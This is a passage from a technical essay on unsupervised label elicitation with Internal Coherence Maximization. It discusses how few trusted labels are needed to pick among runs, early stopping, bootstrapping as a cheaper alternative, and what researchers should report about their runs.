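A few reliable labels can show which concept a run follows, whereas comparing runs with each other cannot. Suppose one run is 75% accurate and another is 46% accurate, the peak and final accuracies in Shrivastava and colleagues' failed Alpaca search. A person labels randomly chosen examples, and the user keeps the run that matches more of the labels. If the runs' errors are independent, 18 labels give a 95% chance that the more accurate run matches more labels than the other.

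Examples on which the two runs agree don't help choose between them, because they count equally for both. The better run is right on 78% of the disputed examples, so a person who labels only those needs just seven labels for the same 95% chance of choosing it. In a dataset of opposing pairs, the seven should come from different pairs. Determining polarity takes even fewer labels. The majority of three labels correctly distinguishes a 90% accurate labeling from its reverse 97% of the time.

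A user with only one run needs more labels. If the user compares the run's output with 30 labels and accepts the run when at least 19 match, they would reject a 75% accurate run about 5% of the time and accept a 46% accurate one about 4% of the time.

The number of labels needed to tell two runs apart rises steeply as their accuracies get closer. Distinguishing a run with 75% accuracy from one with 70% takes about 430 labels on randomly chosen examples, or about 170 on examples where the two runs disagree. A few labels are therefore enough to detect a collapse, a polarity flip or a wrong concept, but not to rank good runs.

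A user could also use trusted labels to decide when to stop a search. The failed Alpaca search would have looked successful if it had stopped when its accuracy peaked. Shrivastava and colleagues decided against reporting the peak result because a user of an unsupervised method may have no good validation set, and because the period of high accuracy was short. Qiu and colleagues favor stopping early and suggest finding the best point by ternary search, which repeatedly narrows a range around the best value. They note that this assumes the user can evaluate the desired property, such as accuracy.

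Finding the peak is difficult even with trusted labels. With 20 labels, the standard error of a measured accuracy of 75% is almost ten percentage points, so the highest of many measurements will often be high partly by chance. Without labels, a user can fix the number of rounds in advance or watch for the share of True labels to approach 0% or 100%. Watching the share detects a collapse to one label but not a drift toward another concept.

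If a user chooses an ICM run with 18 trusted labels, the fair test is whether that run does better than a prompt containing the same 18 labels. Comparing it with an unsupervised method is no longer fair, because the user could have put the labels straight into a prompt. On GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues reached about 68% accuracy with 16 golden labels and no search.

The labels can also guide the search. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* did this with four human labels per country, one for each of four searches, and test accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points. Some of this gain may be chance, because the researchers had picked the three countries with the lowest accuracy, and unusually poor results tend to improve on a second attempt. But chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because test accuracy for Nigeria was 70% when they fixed the labels that ICM found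 hardest to predict and 42% when they chose questions at random.

The main limitation is that trusted labels may not exist for the tasks ICM is meant for. If people share a misconception, their labels will favor the run whose labels reflect it.

### Replacing the search with bootstrapping

Bootstrapping avoids many of ICM's random choices. In the version by Shrivastava and colleagues, the model first labels each example with no other examples in the prompt. Each prompt in the next round includes eight of these predictions, and each prompt in the final round includes 128 of the new predictions.

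Each round of bootstrapping takes one pass through the model per example, so computation grows linearly with the size of the dataset, whereas in ICM it grows with the square. Labeling 1,000 examples takes about 3,000 passes with three rounds of bootstrapping and at least 500,000 with ICM. Bootstrapping took a few minutes with up to 32 examples in the prompt and about 40 minutes with up to 128. A user could therefore do dozens of bootstrapping runs in the time one ICM search takes.

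The method's accuracy is good on the standard tasks. On author gender, feeding the zero-shot predictions back once matched the accuracy of prompts with golden labels. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that of golden labels, while GSM8K needed at least two rounds to improve much. Further rounds or longer final prompts added at most one or two points. The method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's, but this comparison uses ICM's published figures, so ICM might do better with corrected prompts.

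Bootstrapping doesn't fully replace human labels. Golden labels improved accuracy by about ten points on the larger training sets where some of Shrivastava and colleagues' simple methods collapsed.

Bootstrapping needs no random initial labels and has no acceptance test, but some randomness remains. The program still has to choose which predictions go into each prompt and in what order, rounding can change close decisions, and fine-tuning has its own seed.

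In the toy model, bootstrapping would make every run agree, whether or not A is the truth. With an empty prompt, the model gives A's label a probability of 0.71 on every example, so the first round labels everything according to A, and later rounds keep those labels. On LIAR, bootstrapping followed the wrong concept, so switching to it can make results steadier without making them more accurate.

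Even this steadiness depends on choosing the most probable label. Qiu and colleagues analyze a version that instead draws each label at random, given all the earlier ones, and show that with β = 1 it produces labelings in proportion to their joint probabilities. In the toy model, two such runs would both produce the all-A labeling only 31% of the time.

### What to report about the runs

To judge a result from a method like ICM, readers need to know how many runs the researchers did and how they chose among them. If accuracy has a standard deviation of five points and a paper reports the most accurate of five runs, the figure will be about six points above a typical run. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 seeds to assess how robust the methods were, and noted that Burns and colleagues had reported only the seed with the lowest loss. Both practices are legitimate, but the full set shows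 what to expect from a single run, while the lowest-loss result shows what a user gets from ten training attempts and a selection rule.

A useful report of an ICM experiment would include:

- The number of searches started, including any that collapsed or that the researchers abandoned, and the rule for choosing or combining them. If that rule used golden labels, the report should say so.
- The meaning of any "±", and whether each repetition included a new search or only new fine-tuning on the same labels.
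- The settings for each task, including α, K, the temperatures, the numerical precision and the exact prompt, down to trailing spaces.
- The consistency rule as the program applies it, and whether it draws on golden labels.
- The label accuracy and share of True labels for every run at the end of the search, not at its peak.
- The agreement between runs on the same examples.

Comparisons between settings are more precise if each seed uses the same examples in every setting. Qiu and colleagues did this when they compared values of γ, so differences between examples did not add noise to the comparison.

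Researchers could also publish the labelings themselves. The labels for 256 True/False statements fit into 32 bytes, so even hundreds of runs would take little storage. Others could then measure agreement, look for clusters and test new ways of combining runs without spending hours on each search.
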